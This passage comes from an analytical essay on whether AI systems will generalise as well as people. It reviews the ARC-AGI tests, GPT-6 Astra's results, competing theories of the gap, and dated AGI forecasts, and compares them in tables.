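The coverage argument is that a model reasons well only about subjects that appeared often in its training data. If so, a high score on a published test would be weak evidence of how the model would do on the next one, since developers can train on tasks similar to those in the published test.

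In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) compared 82 approaches to Chollet's puzzles. Scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether a system searched for programs, relied on a neural network or combined the two. They take this as a sign that all of these approaches struggle to combine familiar operations in new ways. They also note that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

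Their own figures for the best commercial models don't fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a fall by a factor of only 1.35. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think fell from about 96% to 84.6%. People also do worse on the second test. Vahdati and colleagues cite an average of 77% for online workers on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% for individual test-takers on ARC-AGI-2, a fall by a factor of 1.28. These were different people under different conditions, but a fall as small as Opus 4.6's does little to distinguish models from people.

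The blogger mvakde makes a better case for coverage in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, every model scored far lower on it than on ARC-AGI-1. mvakde argues that a model that had learned to reason in general from the first test would have done well on the second from the start. Models without the extra training for reasoning still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, so mvakde suspects that later gains depended on how many artificial ARC puzzles the developers used in that training.

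The second test was harder, which must explain some of the collapse. Low first scores on ARC-AGI-3 also had a cause unrelated to coverage, since switching on two memory settings tripled Sol's score. Astra's success on the hidden games is harder to explain with the theory, unless Astra had practised on similar games. Developers had time to build such games, because ARC Prize released six preview games in July 2025, fourteen months before Astra's result. The fairest evidence would be a model's first score on a format that no developer knew about, with its memory settings switched on.

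### Continual learning

In Patel's example of learning on the job, a senior researcher shows a junior colleague her code and explains how she thinks, and the colleague picks up her approach without a grade for every step. Patel guesses that someone Sutskever hires becomes a net benefit to the company within about six months. Teaching a model something similar takes custom training with rewards that a program can check.

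The resulting argument is that people owe much of their usefulness to what they learn in a particular job, while a deployed model's parameters don't change after release. The model loses whatever it works out during a session, however quickly it did so, unless the lesson is saved to a file or included in the next round of training. If this is right, models should fall behind people in any job that takes months to master.

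Engineers could let the parameters change during use, but this often causes catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many skills, so a change that helps with a new task can damage old skills. For example, a model that an insurer keeps updating on claims might get worse at writing letters. Margondai and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting among the remaining differences between models and people.

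Sutskever agrees with Patel that continual learning is important. He says that people lack most of the knowledge that models have and make up for it by learning as they go. He therefore imagines that a future superintelligence would be like an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, and that its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

One reply is that notes and longer memories will be enough, without changing a model's parameters. Another, from Patel himself, is that copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. If that works, models could overtake people at learning on the job, where they now seem weakest.

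Astra scored much higher when a harness preserved its earlier reasoning. This supports part of Patel's argument, since poor memory had evidently held Astra back. Engineers could also remove this handicap without changing its parameters, at least for the length of one game. But Astra started every game afresh, and mvakde thinks a harness is unlikely to solve the problem of learning over longer periods.

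### World models and symbols

Some critics think language models have the wrong design. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long argued that a machine needs a world model, which it can use to predict the effects of its actions, and that predicting text is a poor way to get one. Sutskever credits him with observing that young people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. LeCun thinks they can do this because they already know how objects move and only have to learn what the pedals and the wheel do.

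ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 required AI systems to build models of cause and effect efficiently, and that Astra has met this requirement. A system that grew out of text prediction can therefore work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world. But that world has fixed rules, and its objects are blocks of coloured cells. The physical world is much harder. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, as finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Clumsy hardware may partly explain this, but LeCun's argument has held up better for household tasks than for computer games.

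Gary Marcus criticises neural networks for handling explicit rules unreliably. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that scaling alone is not enough. They favour neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises patterns and a conventional program does the planning and reasoning.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites evidence from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Researchers at Tufts University compared models of a type popular in robotics with a hybrid that combines a neural network and a symbolic planner. The popular models solved small versions of the puzzle but failed as the number of rings grew, whereas people who master it find a more robust solution.

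A puzzle with $n$ rings takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three rings and 1,023 for ten. One short rule solves the puzzle at every size. Failure on the larger puzzles therefore suggests that a model never found the rule, though it might also know the rule and occasionally make a wrong move. A model with a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly would solve the three-ring puzzle 99% of the time and the ten-ring puzzle only 36% of the time. According to Margondai and colleagues, critics have disputed the methods of an earlier study that reported a similar collapse.

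At an event in December 2025, Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Nine months later, he took Astra's symbolic notes as support for his position. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of this ability the key unknown and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

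Astra makes it more plausible that symbolic models help a system cope with unfamiliar situations, but less plausible that designers have to build them in. When Astra writes and runs its own programs, the network and code together do roughly what a neuro-symbolic system is supposed to do, so both sides can claim it as a success.

### Broad training

The most direct argument that the gap will close is that tasks have a lot in common. A model that trains on a few tasks can learn a separate trick for each. When it trains on thousands, shared methods, such as trying an action and watching the result, become more useful than any single trick. A new task will then mostly combine things the model already knows how to do.

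One of mvakde's experiments illustrates this with a small network. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 when trained on all the available ARC puzzles together, but only 20% when trained on each puzzle separately, so learning from other puzzles more than doubled its score. Similarly, the small open models in *Game2Player* improved at games that were not in their training.

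A sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, gives DeepMind's MuZero as a counterexample because it can play 57 Atari games but would not be able to play a 58th. The evidence is weakened by the fact that DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so no single network had broad training. The example still shows that the number of things a system can do doesn't measure how well it generalises.

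Supporters of the coverage argument and supporters of broad training both expect more training to help, but they disagree about how much each new field will need. If coverage is all that matters, each new field will need about as much training as the last, whereas if broad training produces a general learner, each should need less.

In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize moves some way towards the second view, accepting that reasoning models can handle tasks further from their exact knowledge if their training covered the broader field. The shrinking lifetimes of the ARC tests also fit this view, but they would shrink too if developers spent more on practice tasks each time, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent.

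### Search and adaptation at test time

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation attribute the first real progress on ARC-AGI-1 mainly to adaptation at test time. Before that, ARC Prize says, developers had scaled up their basic language models by a factor of 50,000 while scores hardly moved. On this theory, the gap between models and people existed largely because models answered too soon, and it should shrink as models get better at trying out ideas.

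A refinement loop is a common way to do this. The company Poetiq, for example, has a language model write a program to solve a puzzle. The system then runs the program, checks the result, fixes any errors and combines several independent attempts, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes. With this loop, Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

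The examples in a puzzle make this possible because the system can use them to reject rules that don't fit. If a model finds the right rule in 5% of its attempts, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.95^{60}$) of including it at least once, and the examples help to pick it out. But a wrong rule may also fit all the examples, and more attempts don't help if the model would never propose the right rule. ARC Prize accepts this second limit when it says that refinement loops still require the model's knowledge to cover the subject.

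When somebody objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC, the company replied that its solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. A more serious restriction is that the approach needs a way to check answers. Puzzle solutions can be checked, and so can programs that come with tests, but an agent writing a strategy for a company has no comparable check.

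Remembering its discoveries helped Astra far more than thinking longer did, which suggests that longer thinking matters less than the theory's supporters might expect. Astra still adapted to each game by using what it had seen on earlier moves.

### Small systems that start from little

Several researchers have built systems that solve ARC puzzles without training them first on text from the web. If a small network can learn a new rule from a few grids, not all machines need the enormous amounts of data that today's language models do.

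The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and improves them in turn in up to 16 rounds. CompressARC looks for the shortest description that accounts for a puzzle's examples, on the theory that a short description must have captured the rule. mvakde's network is an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind language models, and took an hour and a half to train on a single graphics card.

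In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, also searches for short descriptions. It starts with simple programs, then changes and selects them much as evolution does, with hints from hand-written routines that recognise basic patterns. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of ordinary computing and costs $0.000035.

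| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | about 4% |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | – | 13.33% |
| AlexNot combined with Nvidia's 2025 winner | – | 31.53% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, which its developers could study. The combined system's 31.53% on the competition leaderboard is more impressive, since the Nvidia team won in 2025 with 24%. AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that the neural network misses.

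These systems learn from little data partly because their designers supplied knowledge in other ways. AlexNot contains routines for the concepts that the puzzles use. mvakde's network has a built-in representation of each cell's position in the grid, and its score falls to 24% without this. The network also trains on altered copies of the puzzles, with different colours or orientations, which mvakde regards as a kind of cheating. He also argues that the Tiny Recursive Model's advertised count of 7 million parameters leaves out more than 100 million that store information about the puzzles.

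In Chollet's terms, much of this skill comes from prior knowledge rather than intelligence. The systems still show that a program can do fairly well on such puzzles without a trillion words of text, but there is little evidence that this extends beyond coloured grids. Case and Danger have gone furthest beyond them, with a version of AlexNot that rediscovers known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

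The frontier models of 2026 took the opposite approach, using vast training and heavy computation, and scored much higher. Data-efficient methods are therefore no longer necessary for solving these puzzles, though they may still matter for learning where data is scarce.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems might also close the gap by finding the missing ideas themselves. If they can do part of AI research, progress speeds up, and the resulting better systems can do more of it. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel describes one form of this loop, in which a system that learns as well as a person becomes superhuman at machine-learning research and then improves its own learning method.

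OpenAI has claimed a step in this direction. Alberto reports that the company said GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. Post-training is the stage that comes after a model has learned to predict text, and doing it unaided is a considerable feat of engineering. But OpenAI already knew how to post-train a model, so this doesn't show that Sol could invent a better method.

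The evidence against the loop comes from open-ended research, where the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues managed the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. If engineering takes up 80% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 28% of the original time, a gain of about 3.6 times. Even instant engineering would make it only five times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. (The percentages are invented.)

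Sutskever's remarks suggest that this remainder is important. He says there are now more companies than ideas, and notes that some of the field's great advances needed little hardware. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom, used two graphics processors. If the field lacks ideas, and poor generalisation keeps models from having them, the loop can't begin until somebody has closed much of the gap.

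There is a way round this objection, because research on sample efficiency can be cheap and easy to score. mvakde's training run cost 67 cents, and one number was enough to judge whether a change had helped. Current agents are good at tasks with that kind of feedback, so they could try thousands of changes to a small network without needing deep insight. It is uncertain whether an improvement found this way would still work in a very large model. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't help decide the matter, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's development was done by AI systems.

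### Predictions for the next unfamiliar test

Several of these theories could be true together. A model might owe its present skills to dense coverage and still become a general learner once the coverage is broad enough. But the theories predict different results on a test whose format no developer has seen, if the models can use their normal memory features and ordinary people take the same test. Most of the predictions in the table are inferences from the theorists' arguments, since few of the theorists have stated them in this form.

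| Theory | Expected result on the new test | Finding that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation (Sutskever) | Models do much worse than people, and training for this test improves little else | Training for one test improves unrelated work just as much |
| Sample efficiency | Models keep up on short tasks but need far more practice than people on long ones | Models match people on long tasks after equal experience |
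| Coverage | First scores are near zero, then rise as developers train on similar tasks | High first scores on tasks unlike anything in the training data |
| Continual learning (Patel) | Models do well in the first hours and fall behind over weeks | A deployed model improves for months as fast as a new employee |
| World models (LeCun) | Models do well in simple simulated worlds and badly in physical ones | A robot run by a language model learns housework as quickly as a person |
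| Symbolic structure (Marcus) | Models fail as tasks become longer or more open-ended, unless they have symbolic tools | A neural network without such tools stays accurate on much longer versions of a task |
| Broad training | First scores are higher than they were on the previous new test | First scores stay near zero on one new format after another |
| Test-time adaptation | Scores rise with the number of attempts if the system can check its answers | Extra attempts add nothing even when checking is possible |
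| Small, data-efficient systems | A small system with suitable built-in knowledge learns from a handful of examples | Such systems fail on everything except grids and similar puzzles |
| Automated research | Models catch up sooner than on the previous test, without more human effort | Catching up takes as long as before, although AI does more of the research |

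## Forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Hardly anyone has explicitly forecast when AI will generalise as well as people. Forecasters mostly give dates for AGI, for human-level AI or for a score on a named test, and these are different events. The dates run from September 2026 to the next century, and much of that range comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

### Claims that AGI is already here

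At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the launch. Live Science quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats this as a historical claim rather than a measured one. The first smartphones lacked most features of today's phones but still began the smartphone era, and Astra may have begun the AGI era in the same way. Nobody can check that claim for a couple of years. Bauschard himself calls Astra "proto-AGI", because he sees rapid learning but no proof of open-ended invention or of robust intelligence across all of real life.

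In a reply quoted by TNW, Mike Knoop said the evidence is lacking, but he was answering the narrower question of whether Astra meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not settle that question. Brockman and Knoop could both turn out to be right, because Brockman's claim is about how historians will date AGI and Knoop's is about the evidence available in September.

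Similar claims predate Astra. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who coined the term had both recently declared AGI to be here. The best models then scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so they can't have meant efficiency parity. Semafor also reported Chollet's expectation that any rapid rise in scores on the new test would represent real progress towards AGI. Because he said this while scores were still near zero, it is hard to accuse the foundation of playing down Astra's result when it spoke of "meaningful progress" five months later.

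A claim that AGI has arrived can also be true because it defines AGI modestly. The consultancy Forrester divides AGI into four stages and had forecast the first for some time between 2026 and 2030. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* counts that forecast as having come true. But a first-stage system only has to work within one domain under close supervision, carry on related tasks for days, and notice gaps in its knowledge, which it need not fill reliably. A system could meet this definition in insurance and be unable to work in any other field.

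Even one person may use several standards. In a Hacker News thread that intenex started on the day of the launch, users quote two remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In one, he equates AGI with a median human whom a company could hire as a remote co-worker. In the other, from a 2023 interview, he says he would not call OpenAI's mission done if its system couldn't discover new physics, which is more than the median co-worker can do.

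### Chollet's dates

Chollet's forecasts attract attention partly because he built the tests and has a reputation for caution. A Vox article, *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), calls him "a bit of an AI bear". In 2025 he expected AGI in about five years, or around 2030. In March 2026 he said the early 2030s, when he expected ARC Prize to be on its sixth or seventh test. His date had not moved closer, although the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from under 10% to over 50% in the second half of 2025.

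Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, reported two days after the launch that Astra had led Chollet to bring his AGI forecast forward, without giving a new date. His most widely circulated remark is about the ARC-AGI-3 test. As users in the thread quote him, someone asked him at the test's release when a frontier model would saturate it, and he answered "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". Since Astra did so well after about six months, he wrote, progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated.

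Chollet has not applied the same factor to his date for AGI, and doing so wouldn't fit his own account, in which several more tests come before AGI. Five years from March 2026 would be the spring of 2031, and half of that time would end in the autumn of 2028. Designing a test and trying it out on hundreds of people takes ARC Prize months, however fast the models are. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out a year apart. At that rate the sixth test would appear in 2029 and the seventh in 2030, close to Chollet's date. A much earlier date would require ARC Prize to release tests faster or to need fewer of them.

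### Other dated forecasts

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast for AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away (late 2030 to late 2035). By October 2026 he was saying two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029). The near end of his range had come forward by two years and the far end by six. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about the estimates he gave in between. Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his statements may not be purely forecasts.

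Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 must derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail this test, so passing it requires far more than generalising as well as people do, and a model that failed might still have matched them.

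Free Press Journal also mentions Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in January 2025 expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, a period that ends in January 2028. Other forecasters have turned from AGI to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better successors. In October 2026, thezvi's *AI #190* described timelines for this as still shrinking and moving into 2027. Recursive self-improvement could happen without human-like generalisation if most of the work turned out to be engineering with results that a program can check.

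Sceptics give later dates, or none. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, in an interview with Patel, put AGI about a decade away. He has since changed his mind about AI agents. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that he dismissed them as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. He was reassessing how useful agents are to a programmer, which doesn't necessarily change his forecast for AGI. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, also predicts that AGI will not be imminent on that date. Marcus attaches no year to his doubts about open-ended tasks. Yann LeCun made a forecast about method rather than timing when he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, in an interview that Alliancy published in September 2026.

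Surveys and forecasting platforms collect many opinions on one fixed wording. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, somebody with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050 rather than even odds. (The figure is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

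In late July 2026, before Astra, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028 and the "first general AI system" by October 2032. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116.

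| Forecaster | Question | Answer | Nearest meaning of "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | When will people say AGI was created? | About now | None of the four |
| Knoop, September 2026 | Does the evidence show that Astra is AGI? | Not yet | Efficiency parity on all human skills |
| Forrester, 2026 | When will AI be competent in one domain under supervision? | Now | None of the four |
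| Amodei, January 2025 | When will AI beat almost all humans at almost all tasks? | By January 2028 | Score parity on most tasks |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will AI be "weakly general"? | August 2028 | Score parity |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | When will AI have the full range of human cognitive abilities? | 2028 or 2029 | Open-ended learning |
| Chollet, March 2026 | When will AGI arrive? | Early 2030s, since brought forward | Efficiency parity and the test-maker's criterion |
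| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will the first general AI system appear? | October 2032 | Score parity, with harder tests |
| Karpathy | When will AGI arrive? | In about a decade | Open-ended learning |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | Will AGI exist on 1 January 2030? | No | Test-maker's criterion |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines outperform people at every task? | 2047 | Score parity on everything |
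| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | When will AI beat top professionals in every desk job? | 2050, if before 2100 | Open-ended learning, with a high bar |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When could machines take over every occupation? | 2116 | Open-ended learning |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Does success on ARC-AGI-3 prove AGI? | No | Open-ended learning |
| LeCun, September 2026 | Can language models reach human-level intelligence? | No | None of the four |

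The last column involves some judgement, since most forecasters did not have these distinctions in mind.

In a few of the rows, the choice of question changed the date more than the choice of people did. About 1,800 people answered one Metaculus question and about 1,900 the other, yet the two dates are four years apart. The AI Impacts questions sound almost alike, since a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, but the answers differ by 69 years. By contrast, the experts and superforecasters who answered the same question for the Forecasting Research Institute differed by only three years.

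Differences in wording explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. Hassabis expects AGI by the end of 2029, while according to the forum post, it will not exist on 1 January 2030. They may define AGI somewhat differently, but no plausible definition would reconcile the two forecasts.

Another forum post, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone with that view could still expect AGI soon. Chollet shared it in 2025 but expected AGI in about five years, because he thought researchers would combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. The survey question has also become harder to grade. Astra came out of years of scaling,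 but it also learned to reason through reinforcement learning and did best with added memory features, so respondents might disagree about whether it still counts as the approach in the question.

### Forecasts about the ARC tests

Forecasts about ARC-AGI scores are the easiest to grade. In June 2024, when Chollet and Knoop were launching a million-dollar prize for ARC-AGI-1, Patel asked Chollet why the biggest language model of the following year wouldn't saturate it. Chollet thought the question was empirical but was sceptical. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 got its breakthrough score. This was consistent with Chollet's theory, because he had doubted the value of making language models bigger and o3 succeeded largely because of extra training in reasoning. But anyone who had used his theory to forecast the score would have been wrong.

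When the foundation announced o3's result, it said that o3 might score under 30% on the next test, ARC-AGI-2, even with a great deal of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training (quoted in Willison, 2024). The prediction about o3 looks good, since no major reasoning model scored above 8.6% in ARC Prize's comparison of June 2025. The prediction about people looks too high. Individual test-takers averaged 60%, and although a smart person should beat that average, only an exceptional one would reach 95%.

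For ARC-AGI-3, the forecasts missed in the other direction.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Before launch | People will need fewer moves than AI | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| Chollet | February and March 2026 | Saturation in about a year | 99.9% after five months, or 62.7% on the Standard harness |
| A critic of the scoring rules | March 2026 | A leap in scores at the end of 2026 or in 2027 | 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September |
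| Alberto Romero | July 2026 | The trend points to saturation by the end of the year | 99.9% in September, or 62.7% on the Standard harness |

Romero, who reported GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-2, had the easiest task because scores had already begun to climb when he wrote. The critic's earliest date for the leap was nine months away, but it came in about four months.

One user in the Hacker News thread wasn't impressed that Chollet was off by a factor of two, arguing that a real surprise would be a miss by an order of magnitude. That seems fair, since six months is a modest error in a forecast of "about a year". The forecast was also conditional. Chollet had written in February that models did very badly with a minimal harness, but that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test directly. If OpenAI did target it, he was less wrong than he suggested, but outsiders don't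 know whether it did.

The official leaderboard may also have given forecasters too low a starting point. In July it showed Sol at 7.8%, but intenex quotes a note on the published scorecard estimating that Sol would have scored about 30% with a harness like the one behind Astra's 99.9%. The foundation did expect part of this change. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it thought the best ideas from outside harnesses would eventually be built into the models, as had happened with prompts that ask a model to reason step by step. By July, OpenAI was offering two such features, retained reasoning and compaction.

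### The wider record

Expert panels have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Vox wrote in a headline that the experts in an earlier forecasting tournament "were all wrong". If the same people are also underestimating progress towards AGI, the 2050 forecast is too late. But their AGI question covers every desk job and sets a very high bar, so errors in forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to it.

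Famous individual predictions have tended to fail in the opposite way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small website that tracks 11 of them. By September 2026 it had graded five and counted one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were all too optimistic about the technology:

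- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton).
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman).

One success in five is weak evidence. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. But the site collects "the loudest" predictions, and the people who make those probably tend to be overconfident.

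Still, the two kinds of error are compatible. The one correct prediction was about an exam with checkable answers, where the cautious forecasters were also too slow, and the failed predictions were about whole occupations or intelligence in general. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus guessed that it would do best in fields where answers can be verified. METR's November results support his guess so far, with long checkable tasks going well and open-ended ones badly. If this pattern holds, forecasts of when AI will master a new test should move earlier, but forecasts of when AI will learn a job as a new employee does should not, and may need to move later.

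The forum post's forecast about 2030 can't be graded yet, but it has already lost some of its support. The post relied partly on frontier models' low scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which it described as a deliberately low bar. Sol has since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The post's other reasons included slow progress between models and absurd everyday errors, such as a model failing to see that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. The prediction may still come true, but anyone who took the low scores as evidence against AGI should take Sol's score as at least some evidence for it.

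Expert opinion can change faster than the evidence warrants. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video explaining why many experts' timelines had grown longer over the previous year. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward shorter timelines.

### Extrapolating from the lifetimes of the tests

The three ARC tests lasted about five years, nine months and five months. It seems natural to extrapolate and ask when a new test will last no time.

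Suppose that each test lasts a fixed fraction $r$ as long as the one before, and that the next test appears on the day its predecessor falls. If the latest test lasted $L$ months, all the later ones together will last

$$L\,(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{L\,r}{1-r}$$

The drop from nine months to 5.3 months gives an $r$ of about 0.6. With $L = 5.3$, the sum is about eight months, so every future test would be beaten by May 2027. With the earlier drop, from five years to nine months, $r$ is 0.15 and the sum is less than one month.

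The date falls in May only because the calculation assumes that new tests appear without delay. On that assumption, ARC Prize would have to design and release infinitely many tests in eight months, the later ones lasting only seconds. Suppose it releases one test every March, as it did in 2025 and 2026, and that lifetimes keep shrinking at the same rate. ARC-AGI-4 would last a little over three months, ARC-AGI-5 about two, ARC-AGI-6 a little over one and ARC-AGI-7 about three weeks. Designers could keep reopening the gap every spring indefinitely, though it would close sooner each time.

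Shrinking lifetimes measure how quickly developers catch up with a test, whereas the test-maker's criterion depends on whether anyone can still build a new one. Using lifetimes to predict when the gap will close completely requires assuming that new tests will run out. Nothing in the lifetimes supports that assumption, because new tests could remain easy to invent even if developers beat each one within a week, and the last possible test could take them years.

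The series is also less regular than it looks. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years partly because few laboratories cared about it early on. It lasted only six months after the million-dollar prize launched in June 2024. Counting from that launch, the series is six, nine and five months, which isn't a clear trend. But this count leaves out the several years of competitions and the large improvements in language models that came before the prize.

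First scores on new ARC-AGI tests have stayed low. The best models started near zero on ARC-AGI-2, and the highest score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%. We would expect first scores to rise if designers were running out of tasks that models can't do. But ARC Prize looks for such tasks, so the low scores are partly due to selection, and we can't tell from them how many ideas the designers had to discard first.

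Human testers' results may be a better sign. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and about 76% on its easier training puzzles. People averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and they finished 42% of their attempts at the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The drop from 64% to 60% is small, and the three tests used different measures and conditions, so it would be foolish to predict a date from these results. But people did worse on each new test, as one would expect if designers were finding it harder to make tasks that models fail and people can still solve. The designers had forecast that a smart person would score 95% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that they did not intend to make the tests harder for people.

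The ARC Prize Foundation is considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Such tests could be valuable, but most people have never improved a learning algorithm or invented anything of note, so if models failed the tests, that alone would not show that ordinary people generalise better.

Patel's argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) suggests that reasons for new tests will not run out soon. He defends people who raise the bar for AGI after each success. Office and professional workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, he says, and if models could do what these workers do, companies would pay trillions to use them. He put the AI laboratories' revenue at about four orders of magnitude less than that. When a model passes a test that was supposed to require general intelligence and companies still can't replace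 their staff with it, he thinks it reasonable to conclude that the test left something out. Revenue is a poor measure of generalisation, for reasons that include bought skill and slow-moving companies. But test designers could still use the argument by testing for whatever a new employee does in her first few months that the model cannot. Such tests would take months to run, so even if models passed them at the first attempt, nobody would know within the five months that ARC-AGI-3 lasted.

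## Tests that could settle the question

ARC Prize was already working on a fourth test when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mike Knoop, reports that the foundation also had plans for a fifth and hoped to release one a year for two years if AI progress justified it, though Knoop did not commit to a timetable. At that pace, ARC-AGI-4 would appear in about March 2027. Knoop said that ARC Prize will stop when it runs out of gaps to test, and that people can then declare AGI.

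Case and Danger call ARC-AGI-4 a test of open-ended innovation, but they note that the ARC Prize Foundation had published nothing official about it when they wrote. Their description fits the plans in the foundation's post on GPT-6 Astra. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a goal set by its designer, and the player finishes by finding it. A test of innovation might have no such goal, which would make it harder to score.

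Such a test could involve small inventions, so that ordinary people could manage it. For example, each player could get a few game pieces with known rules and have to design a level that strangers will find solvable but not trivial. Children do something similar when they make up a playground game. Other people would then play the levels without knowing whether a person or a model had designed them.

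ARC Prize's human testing for ARC-AGI-2 left over some very difficult puzzles, and ARC Prize suggested in passing that they might one day become "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme!". Such a test would compare models with exceptional puzzle-solvers, so a model could fail it and still generalise better than most people.

### A bet on ten tasks

OpenAI did not give a test for its claim about Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester reports that Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and then pointed to ten requirements of his own.

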